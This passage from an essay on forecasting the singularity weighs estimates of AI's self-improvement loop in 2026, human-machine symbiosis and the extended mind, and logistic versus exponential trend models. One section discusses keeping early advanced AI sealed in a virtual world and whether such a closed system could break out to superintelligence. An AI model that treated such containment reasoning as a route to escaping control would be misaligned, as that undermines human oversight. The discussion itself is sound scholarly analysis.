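Chalmers can answer part of this objection with his restricted thesis, which needs the pattern to hold only for dozens of generations. But the Turing example doesn't show that it would hold for even two. Thorstad is right that the philosophers had almost no data on the strength of the self-improvement loop. When he wrote, AI was doing little AI research, so there was not much to measure.

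### How strong the loop was in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough of this research to allow a first estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more people or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They point out that automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the automated researchers improved. Good was therefore too quick to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

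Their calculation follows one trip round the loop. It uses these estimates:

- The efficiency of training has tripled every year, and so has research effort. A 1 per cent increase in effort has therefore gone with a 1 per cent increase in efficiency.
- A 1 per cent increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points increase research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent for every point on the index.

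No study has measured the real figure, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

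Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. Staff are also only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than their speed does. However, an average over sixteen months or more can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think each extra point probably adds more to research now than it used to.

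The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a loop that returned 9 per cent would already sustain itself. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort were growing sixfold a year and efficiency only threefold, the threshold would be about 25 per cent.

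In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose". They discuss several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This weakens Thorstad's case for giving the idea little credence, though it doesn't provide the strong positive evidence he asks for.

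AI companies' own measures are better evidence of how much work AI does than of how strong the self-improvement loop is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is speeding up its work by handing more AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. Cunningham and colleagues report two of the figures behind this account. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025.

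The increase in code overstates the gain in research, since more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. The figures for research decisions are more useful to a forecaster, because judgement is one of the inputs most likely to limit an automated laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater AI participation in research doesn't by itself show a sustained feedback process. The improvements from one cycle also have to increase the capacity to make further ones.

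None of these figures shows a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The closest is the speedup in Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which was just under twofold and may partly reflect the company catching up with its rivals. Forecasters disagree about what will come next. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, how likely it was that the combined growth of computing power and efficiency would triple in speed by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

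An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to be better at some parts of the work than others. It should help most with tasks where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing software run faster, and less where checking takes many, such as designing a new kind of model.

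The same unevenness could keep an acceleration from reaching the wider economy. The loop requires only that AI get better at AI research. As in the version of Chalmers's argument that doesn't rely on "intelligence", other abilities will accelerate only if they improve along with the ones that drive the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration confined to easily checked work is more likely than a general one. Mathematics and programming could then advance quickly while fields where work is harder to check advanced slowly.

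Holding computing power fixed leaves out another source of feedback. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which companies can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in a larger model but leave it out of their calculation because they expect it to work more slowly.

### Whether these models escape extrapolation

Process models still rely on numbers that come mostly from past trends. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, and they don't expect it to hold if self-improvement speeds up progress. They estimate the link between efficiency and capability by fitting a line to the scores of past models. A forecaster who uses these figures extrapolates the strength of the self-improvement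 loop, whereas METR extrapolates the time horizon.

Ord also argues that if modellers don't assume growth follows a power of A, no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will reach infinity, because this depends on the whole future path. A system might improve by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, growth would be finite at every date, but a modeller who considered only powers of A would conclude that it was hyperbolic. Ord still counts measurements of strong feedback as evidence for an explosion, and suggests that AI companies should also report their generation times.

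Unlike METR's trend line, these models let forecasters ask whether better algorithms could drive an explosion if companies stopped adding computing power. The equation for r assumes that they could. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some improvements may be useful only on bigger computers.

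Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals T, the computing power used for training, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect, so the explosion stops however strong the feedback was at the start. They also offer a more optimistic explanation for the finding. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them, and might find other methods if computing power stopped growing.

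The models also share the difficulty of measuring intelligence, because A usually stands for efficiency. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but matching an old model more efficiently is not the same as creating a new ability. Ord regards models of efficiency as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed in fields where no algorithm can rate the answers.

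Some measures could reach infinity without a dramatic change in the world. Engineers often record the average time a machine runs between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some type of task, this average would become infinite, but the system's accuracy would only have reached 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

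Forecasters could rely less on past trends if they measured the loop directly. According to the METR note, the most uncertain link is how much an increase in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. A company could run one before each release by giving the new model to some of its research teams while the others kept the old one. Comparing the results across releases would show whether the return per point was rising towards the threshold.

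## The view that people and machines advance together

Models of self-improvement describe what would happen if AI systems did their own research. In 2026 people still directed that research and used AI to do it faster, so the improving system included both people and AI. Some thinkers believe that this combined system is what grows more intelligent, and consider it a mistake to forecast machines by themselves.

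Proponents of this view disagree about what joins people to machines. Kurzweil expects implants to do it. Two computing pioneers of the 1960s, and later Vinge, hoped that better tools and ways of working would. Some philosophers and social theorists think that human thought has always extended beyond the brain, so new machines only enlarge a system that already exists.

### Implants

Kurzweil thinks brains are at a serious disadvantage because they can't copy what they know. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gives the example of learning French. He can't transfer the language to anyone else, because his knowledge of it consists of intricate patterns of connections and chemicals among his neurons. Machines can copy what they know, which is one reason he expects them to overtake people.

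Implants would give people some of the same advantages. Doctors already use them to restore hearing and to reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Kurzweil predicted that during the 2020s they would improve people's senses, memory and thinking, but more than halfway through the decade they are still medical treatments. He also predicted that by 2030 friends would meet in convincing virtual places instead of telephoning. He expected people to merge with their technology before the end of the century, and now expects this to begin in the 2030s.

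Kurzweil hopes that nanobots will link brains to computers by exchanging signals with neurons, and he bases this hope on miniaturisation. Transistors were shrinking about fivefold in each dimension every ten years. A device that shrank at this rate would have 1/125 of its original volume after one decade and less than 1/15,000 after two. But engineers would also need to know which signals the nanobots should send.

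Vinge recognised that linking brains directly to computers would be hard. He thought a link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that the brain could probably learn to use it even if surgeons connected it to only roughly the right neurons. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel without giving up an existing one would be much harder. He suggested that the brain might have to grow around the electrodes from the embryo onwards.

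Kurzweil's merger therefore depends on brain science in a way that AI no longer does. Engineers can't connect a computer to someone's memory without understanding the brain, so the complexity brake could delay implants long after it has stopped delaying AI.

Even a successful merger of people and machines might add little to a forecast. If the artificial part of a mind had a million times the capacity of the biological part, nearly all further growth would come from the artificial part. Kurzweil asks what difference would remain between a brain enhanced a millionfold by implants and an enhanced machine copied from a brain. His forecast of when the merged mind will arrive is mostly a forecast of progress in computers, combined with the hope that people will stay attached to them.

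### Better tools and methods

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted a close partnership between people and computers that needed no surgery. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of a fig tree that depends on one species of insect to pollinate it, while the insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary. He contrasted this kind of partnership with machines that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and with automated systems in which people do whatever engineers have failed to automate.

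As evidence, Licklider used a record he kept in 1957 of the hours he spent on technical thinking. About 85 per cent of that time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. To compare six experiments that each used a different measure of noise, he spent several hours converting the results to a common form, after which he needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, but concluded that computers could do most of this preparatory work better than people. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would test the hypotheses against data and handle the routine work between decisions.

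Two of the obstacles he identified were speed and language. The computers of 1960 were too fast and expensive for one person to use alone, so he expected many people to share each machine and imagined a network of "thinking centers" within ten or fifteen years. He thought the language problem was worse. People tell one another what they want to achieve, but a computer needed instructions for every step. Cheap personal computers later solved the first problem, and language models, which accept a goal in ordinary words, have solved much of the second.

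Licklider thought the partnership would be temporary and conceded that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider took this to leave five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The partnership has lasted about sixty years so far, which is within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it. He more usefully predicted that people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances during this period.

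The engineer Douglas Engelbart argued in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* that a better tool increases the intelligence of a whole system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Writing a memo, for example, requires the idea of a memo, a pencil or typewriter, a method for planning and drafting, and practice in all of these. He thought the amplified intelligence belonged to the system because organised parts can do together what none of them can do alone. He did not claim that tools raise anyone's native intelligence.

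Engelbart tested part of this idea by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to make the letters larger. He asked how civilisation would have developed if this had been the best writing tool. People would have kept fewer records and written fewer long arguments, so commerce, government and perhaps thought would have taken different forms.

Engelbart described a writing machine, not yet built, that could quickly copy passages from old drafts. At first it would save its user some typing. Because it also made text easy to rearrange, she could then write down ideas in any order, keep more complex files and attempt problems that had been too complicated to handle. A change in a tool can therefore make new methods worthwhile, and these can create a use for further tools, forming a self-improvement loop that includes a trained person. Engelbart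 expected research on the whole system to speed up this loop considerably beyond the pace the market had achieved, but he gave no date or rate.

He also thought that researchers could proceed without waiting for a theory of mental processes, because they could observe which tools helped. Allen and Greaves took a different view half a century later. The success of word processors and search engines supports his view, since their designers did not need to know how the brain stores a sentence.

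Vinge turned this programme into a possible route to the singularity. He called it intelligence amplification, which meant improving people's performance with tools, interfaces or implants instead of building separate machine minds. He thought that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, designing programs that took guidance from their users as well as giving it, and treating a working group as a "combination organism". He thought the Internet was developing fastest and might produce a singularity first.

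His window of 2005 to 2030 covers intelligence amplification as well as AI, but he thought amplification was probably much easier. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing human minds, and he expected building on those minds to be simpler than working out what people are and then making machines with all the same qualities.

The argument made sense in 1993, before developers could build capable AI by training it, without first understanding the mind. Training has also made the two routes harder to tell apart, because the most powerful tool for amplifying a person's intelligence is now an AI system that can do some of the work by itself.

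### Otto's notebook

Engelbart attributed the amplified intelligence to a system that includes the tool. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that outside resources can be parts of a person's mind, a thesis known as the extended mind. In his singularity argument, however, Chalmers treats an AI system as the thing that improves.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers it. They argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

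They support this with the parity principle, which holds that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head. According to *Enacting Media* (2021), a device must be reliable, trustworthy and accessible to count as part of someone's thinking.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that relying on a tool doesn't make it part of a mind. They accept that Otto's notebook affects his thinking, but deny that everything connected to a thinking process is part of it. They also argue that the marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, mean something only because people gave them meaning. Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, describe a similar intuition, that Otto merely has a belief in his head that the notebook is a dependable place to keep information.

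A supporter of Clark and Chalmers can answer that a belief is whatever guides behaviour in the right way, and that the address in the notebook guides Otto as Inga's memory guides her. One could equally say that Inga merely relies on her memory. This is a fair reply to the point about reliance, but it doesn't settle the one about meaning. Clark and Chalmers also argue that an object is part of the thinking process if removing it makes the person less competent. This argument is weaker, because it would make the electricity supply part of the mind of everyone in an office.

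Forecasters don't need to settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind or only a tool, because he gets to the museum either way and they are predicting what people and machines can do. A later development of the thesis is more useful to them. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* (2017) quotes Clark and the philosopher Robert Wilson, who describe the inner and outer contributions to thought as "typically highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated". Otto's notebook replaces something a healthy brain does, but a telescope or a spreadsheet adds something the brain can't do. A machine that adds to a person's abilities makes the person more useful, while one that duplicates them may make the person unnecessary.

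Clark applied his view to chatbots and similar systems in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and other resources, and that remembering this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI "in the near future". This prediction is about people's habits and does not cover how intelligent the combined system will become.

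Clark doesn't think extending the mind is always good. "Offloading begets offloading," he told New Scientist. People who hand more of their thinking to devices use their brains less, which can lead them to hand over still more. He also worries about what would happen to people who depended on online AI if it became unavailable.

Generative AI fits the extended mind thesis less well than Otto's notebook does. The notebook contains what Otto wrote, whereas a language model composes a new answer each time. That answer may be wrong, and the company that runs the model can replace it overnight. A user who trusts the model as Otto trusts his notebook will sometimes be misled, and one who checks every answer is treating it more like an adviser than a memory.

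### Cyborgs from the start

In the National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* (2009), the historian Timothy Lenoir extends Clark's idea to all of human history. He wants to move away from the story of a new robot species replacing humanity, and adopts Clark's phrase "We have always been cyborgs". In his account, the first human singularity was the use of symbols.

Lenoir draws on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and the psychologist Merlin Donald. Deacon starts with early human ancestors who used stone tools and hunted. To share the benefits of hunting, they needed lasting agreements about who would provide for whom and who would have children with whom. Apes communicate with calls, postures and displays, but these cannot express a promise, which has no location or physical form, so the group needed symbols. Once people used symbols, natural selection favoured those whose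 brains handled them well, and the front part of the brain grew. At the same time, languages changed to suit the brains of the people who learned them. On this theory, culture came first and drove much of the brain's later evolution.

The human brain has changed little in size since *Homo sapiens* appeared 100,000 to 200,000 years ago. Lenoir attributes much of the rapid growth of culture since then to memory outside the body, especially written records, and he thinks the Internet is accelerating this process further. He also draws on the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, who expects people to become "posthuman" through feedback between human perception, which is mostly analogue, and digital processing that covers more and more of life. Hayles thinks the idea that the universe is itself a kind of digital computer is important to Kurzweil and others who expect a posthuman singularity,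 but she considers it unproven.

The history is good evidence that past gains in human ability came from people and their tools together, since the brain alone can't account for them. It doesn't give a date or a threshold, because on Lenoir's view every important change in media changes how people think.

A reader commenting below the essay complains of "something of a bait-and-switch", because Lenoir begins with machines that might surpass human intelligence and ends by redefining people as cyborgs. The complaint is fair. Even if people have always been cyborgs, machines could still surpass them, and redefining people would not delay that.

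However, Lenoir's account exposes an ambiguity in the forecasts. A program that beats an unaided person may not beat a person who can use the same program. That person can copy the program's answers, so the pair need never do worse than the program if the person knows when not to interfere. Machines have surpassed people in this stronger sense only when human judgement adds nothing to the machines' results. That could happen years after machines surpass people working alone, so forecasters should specify which date they mean.

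### Heylighen's Global Brain

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen makes the strongest claim of this kind, that superhuman intelligence can arise only in a network that includes people. Heylighen, in *A brain in a vat cannot break out* (2012), was answering Chalmers, who had suggested that developers might keep the first advanced AI systems safely inside a sealed virtual world. The argument has four premises:

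1. Intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world, through senses and actions.
2. A closed AI system lacks this interaction.
3. Superhuman intelligence therefore can't emerge in a closed system, however often the system redesigns itself.
4. The only system with enough interaction is a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies.

Heylighen concludes that any superhuman intelligence will take the form of this network, which he calls the Global Brain. His third premise follows from the first two, but the fourth is a separate claim. Someone could accept that a sealed computer will never become superintelligent and still expect an AI system with cameras, robots and an Internet connection to do so.

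Heylighen and Beigi explain how a network could think at all. They define an agent as something that has to be present for a change to happen but isn't altered by it:

A + X → A + Y

Here the agent A turns situation X into situation Y. A series of such actions may always end in the same situation. If an outside event disturbs that situation and the agent's actions restore it, the agent behaves as though the situation were its goal. A whole network can have a goal in this sense even if none of its members does. For example, a market may return to the same price after each shock, although no trader is aiming for that price.

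This definition makes it possible to speak of a network's goals without imagining a giant mind. But a thermostat that keeps a room at 21 degrees also has a goal in this sense, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a network is intelligent, let alone superhuman. Heylighen and Beigi accept that the thermostat has a goal. They regard mind as a property of all active matter, and think the extended mind thesis is misguided because it starts from the brain and extends the mind only a little way beyond it.

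Modern AI provides a better test of Heylighen's argument than was available in 2012. Language models learned from an enormous record of what people have seen, done and thought, so their abilities do come from a network of people and machines. However, they acquired broad abilities without bodies or the sensory interaction that the first premise requires. Heylighen could reply that the models benefit indirectly from the bodily experience of the people who wrote the text. This is plausible and helps explain why developers need so much human writing. It also weakens the premise, because a system can then get much of what it needs from a stored record.

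The program that taught itself Go is a clearer exception. General intelligence might not develop in the same way, because the world has no complete set of rules, but the program's success shows that isolation doesn't prevent superhuman ability wherever a computer can simulate everything that matters.

Few of today's most capable systems fit the second premise. AI agents write programs, run them, read the error messages and try again. They also search the web and operate other software. This gives them far more contact with the world than a brain in a vat has. Developers provide this contact because it makes the agents more capable, as Heylighen would expect.

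Heylighen's conclusion is harder to defend for the same reason. An AI system that uses tools can meet the first premise without human partners. It would still depend on people for electricity, chips and much of its training data, but a chemist also depends on glassmakers, and we don't credit them with helping to develop her theory. To establish the fourth premise, he would need to identify something that people contribute and machines can't get by other means. METR's November results suggest that research judgement was such a contribution in 2026 but may not remain one.

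*GPT is all you need* (2025) leaves the same question open. It proposes a "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence made up of people and AI agents in continuous partnership, and treats human minds as irreplaceable parts of it. If people are irreplaceable, forecasts of machines alone are about the wrong system, but whether they are irreplaceable is the point in dispute. Heylighen's argument can't give a date either, because it concerns where superhuman intelligence could arise and includes no measure of how intelligent the network is or how fast it improves.

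### When people become the slow part

A partnership can hold back its faster member, and Licklider's record of his working day shows how soon this could happen. He spent 85 per cent of his time on preparatory work and the other 15 per cent thinking. If a computer had done the preparation ten times as fast, he would have finished everything about 4.3 times as fast. Even a computer that did it instantly would have made him at most 6.7 times as fast, because he would still have needed the same amount of time to think.

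To go faster, Licklider would have had to hand over some of the thinking. If the computer had also done nine-tenths of the thinking instantly, the pair would have been 67 times as fast, but he would have been doing only 1.5 per cent of the original work. A human-machine system can therefore either keep the human share of the work and accept a limit on its speed, or exceed that limit by reducing the human share. Competition between companies would push towards the second choice.

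Licklider could accept this without giving up his view, since he thought symbiosis was a stage on the way to machines that think on their own. He said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". Kurzweil's answer is to speed up the human part with implants. But the implants would have to do more and more of the thinking, because neurons can't speed up to match them.

Engelbart's approach suggests that a better answer is to change the method of work as well as the tool. People slow a process down only where it has to wait for them. Suppose AI agents can do a month of research in a day, and a scientist reviews their results every evening. The agents work at full speed between reviews, and the scientist still decides the direction of the research. But she now makes one decision for each month of research, when she might once have made twenty. She loses little by leaving the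 other decisions to agents with good judgement, but agents with poor judgement can waste a month's work before she notices.

Under this reply, people stay in the system for as long as their occasional decisions are better than machines' decisions. Judgement would then matter more than speed, so a slow person with better judgement could remain valuable for a long time. But people may not keep this advantage. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview already did better than human researchers more often than not, so some laboratories may soon let machines decide in order to get better decisions as well as to save time.

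## How long technological exponentials last

Kurzweil's forecast requires computing power per dollar to keep growing exponentially for decades, and METR's projections require a few more doublings of the time horizon. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks such trends are always temporary. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve, because its speed depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much is still possible. He thinks this law applies to animal populations, epidemics, rumours and the sales of new products.

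The equation of the curve is

X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which X reaches half of it, and a sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential Me^(a(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic formula by the exponential gives 1 − X/M, so the logistic curve is below the exponential by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10 per cent below at 10 per cent of the ceiling, and 50 per cent below at half the ceiling. The table shows a quantity that doubles every two years at first.

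| Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall below the exponential | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Growth still to come | Time until the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 years | 100-fold | 13 years |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 10-fold | 6 years |
| 25% | 2.7 years | 4-fold | 3 years |
| 50% | 4.0 years | 2-fold | none |
| 90% | 20 years | 1.1-fold | passed 6 years ago |

A forecaster whose measurements are accurate to 10 per cent would see nothing wrong until the ceiling was only ten times the current level.

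Modis goes further and claims that the trends behind the singularity have only about one order of magnitude left. He argues that growth has no serious effect on society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling, so trends that have only just begun to transform society can't have much more than tenfold growth ahead. As examples, he puts oil production in the United States at 7 per cent of its ceiling when cars had replaced horses, world population at 8 per cent and Moore's law at about 12 per cent. This argument is much weaker than his mathematics, because he chose the moment of "serious effect" by eye and had to assume a ceiling for Moore's law to calculate its percentage.

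### Chains of S-curves

Kurzweil answers that a cascade of S-curves, one for each paradigm, adds up to an exponential. In a reply published by Edge, he told a critic that this pattern becomes clearer as he adds more machines to his charts.

Modis has also studied cascades, and accepts that a new curve can start where the last one ends. But he adds in *There will be no singularity* (2011) that growth is slow between curves. He also argues that the small curves fit inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. For example, Italy built its railways in three waves that together form one large S-curve.

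Whether a cascade stays exponential depends on the size and timing of its steps. If each new technology raises the ceiling tenfold and arrives ten years after the last, the average doubling time is about three years. If the next one takes twenty years to arrive, the average doubling time for that step is about six years. If each technology raises the ceiling by a smaller factor than the one before, the cascade itself starts to level off.

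American oil output peaked in 1970 and then mostly fell for almost four decades, until fracking started a new wave of growth. Output passed the old record in 2018. Kurzweil was right that a new technology can restart growth, but a forecaster in 1970 who expected one soon would have been badly wrong. The data on computing show no comparable gap, even though the industry changed paradigm four times in the twentieth century.

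Modis gave dates and ceilings for some of his own forecasts, and several have failed:

- In 2012 he reasoned that Moore's law had about three generations left, which would raise the number of transistors on a processor less than eightfold. Intel's Poulson chip, the newest on his chart, had 3.1 billion. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, thirty times as many.
- He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years. By 2024 about two-thirds of the whole world was online.
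- He inferred from the shrinking intervals between versions of Windows that its technology was more than two-thirds exhausted. Windows 10 then lasted six years before Microsoft replaced it, longer than any earlier version.

These ceilings were too low because data from the early part of an S-curve contain almost no information about where it levels off. For example, when Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since 1900, it levelled off this century at no more than about ten billion people. Fitting the curve to data since the time of Christ gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, though he acknowledges that this estimate is very uncertain. He is right that growth in a finite world must slow, but forecasters can't infer from this whether it will slow before or after machines match human intelligence.

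Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, compared exponential and logistic curves using milestones in the history of the universe. He calculates that exponential growth would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033. This test has the same weakness as Kurzweil's graph of milestones, because the result depends on which events someone chooses to count. A historian in 2050 might well count the rise of neural networks in the 2010s as a milestone.

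### The history of Moore's law

In 2003 the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged Kurzweil's account of the past, arguing that the popular versions of Moore's law didn't match the history of microchips and that this history didn't support the claim that progress was accelerating. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, described a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed it to every two years. The most commonly quoted figure, 18 months, came from another Intel executive, David House. Modis treats these revisions as a sign that growth was already slowing.

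Kurzweil answered that his case depended on the price and performance of whole computers, which had improved exponentially even if people disagreed about the doubling time of one component.

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and a 2023 processor had 92 billion. That is 25 doublings in 52 years, or one every 2.1 years, so Moore's revised rule of doubling every two years has described the largest processors well for half a century. This is good evidence for a long exponential. But Tuomi was right to doubt that it was accelerating, because the doubling time is still about two years.

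### Waves fitted to AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply the idea of a cascade to AI. Their main data are the cumulative number of notable AI systems built by each year from 1950 to 2023. They fit a sum of three logistic waves, one for each of the field's booms. The waves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. On this fit, AI was developing fastest in about 2024, and the present wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. Jin and colleagues conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

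The plateau is built into the model, because any sum of a fixed number of logistic waves eventually levels off. Jin and colleagues used three waves because the usual history of AI has three peaks and two troughs. They showed that a single wave fits much worse, but didn't test two or four. If a fourth wave had begun in the early 2020s, its first years would look like part of the third, and the fit would put the plateau too low and too early.

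The data don't clearly favour their model either. The Akaike information criterion rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The three-wave model scores 168.55 and a log-periodic power law scores 168.88, which is practically a tie. Yet the two models have opposite implications for the singularity. In the usual form of the power law, which economists use for financial bubbles, growth speeds up towards a critical date.

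A more serious problem appears when Jin and colleagues divide the systems into those from universities, companies and collaborations between them. The latest waves in these groups have their midpoints in 2017, 2022 and 2021, but the midpoint for all systems together is 2024. A total can't grow fastest after growth in all its parts has peaked. The ceilings also differ, with the waves adding up to 1,743 systems for the total but only 1,255 for the three groups combined. The estimated date of peak growth therefore depends on how the researcher divides the data, and it is more uncertain than the confidence bands around the curve suggest.

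As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted single logistic curves to the number of AI papers posted online. The curve for all papers also has its midpoint in about 2024, but the one for language research has its midpoint in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. It seems unlikely that interest in language models was already past its peak.

### Tests on many technologies

A better way to find out how long exponentials last is to test many of them together. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data available by an earlier year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

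One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. Under it, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law forecast costs slightly better than the others. The two formulas give almost the same forecasts because production of nearly every technology in the sample grew exponentially, which makes the formulas mathematically equivalent.

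The two formulas would give different forecasts if production sped up or slowed down, but the sample had too few such cases to show which would do better. Someone who extends a cost curve through time may therefore be assuming, without noticing, that the industry will keep expanding. Switching formulas is unlikely to fix a bad forecast, since *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one formula makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction.

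Exponential improvement was common. Computing was unusual only in how fast it improved, and Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that over long periods it had improved faster than exponentially. But forecasts further into the future had larger errors. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that the price of solar electricity would be 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

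Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly the errors should grow. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random amount with standard deviation K. Its effect is permanent. If a factory fire or a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's improvement starts from the higher level, and the cost does not tend to return to the old trend line.

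Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. In the simplest version, the squared error is on average about

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate every year. The second comes from errors in the estimated drift and grows faster, because a small error in a line's slope moves its far end a long way. More data reduce the second term but not the first.

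For the price of a transistor, Farmer and Lafond have 37 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.50 (a fall of 39 per cent a year) and a K of 0.24. The central forecast is that the price will fall by a factor of e^5, or 148, over ten years. The bracket in the formula is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, and multiplying by 0.24² gives a squared error of 0.73. They also found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which in this case raises the squared error to 1.32. The typical error is the square root of that, 1.15. About 95 per cent of outcomes fall within two typical errors of the forecast, which is a factor of e^2.3, or 10, in either direction.

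| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in price | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.0 to 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.7 to 55-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 15 to 1,500-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 590 to 820,000-fold |

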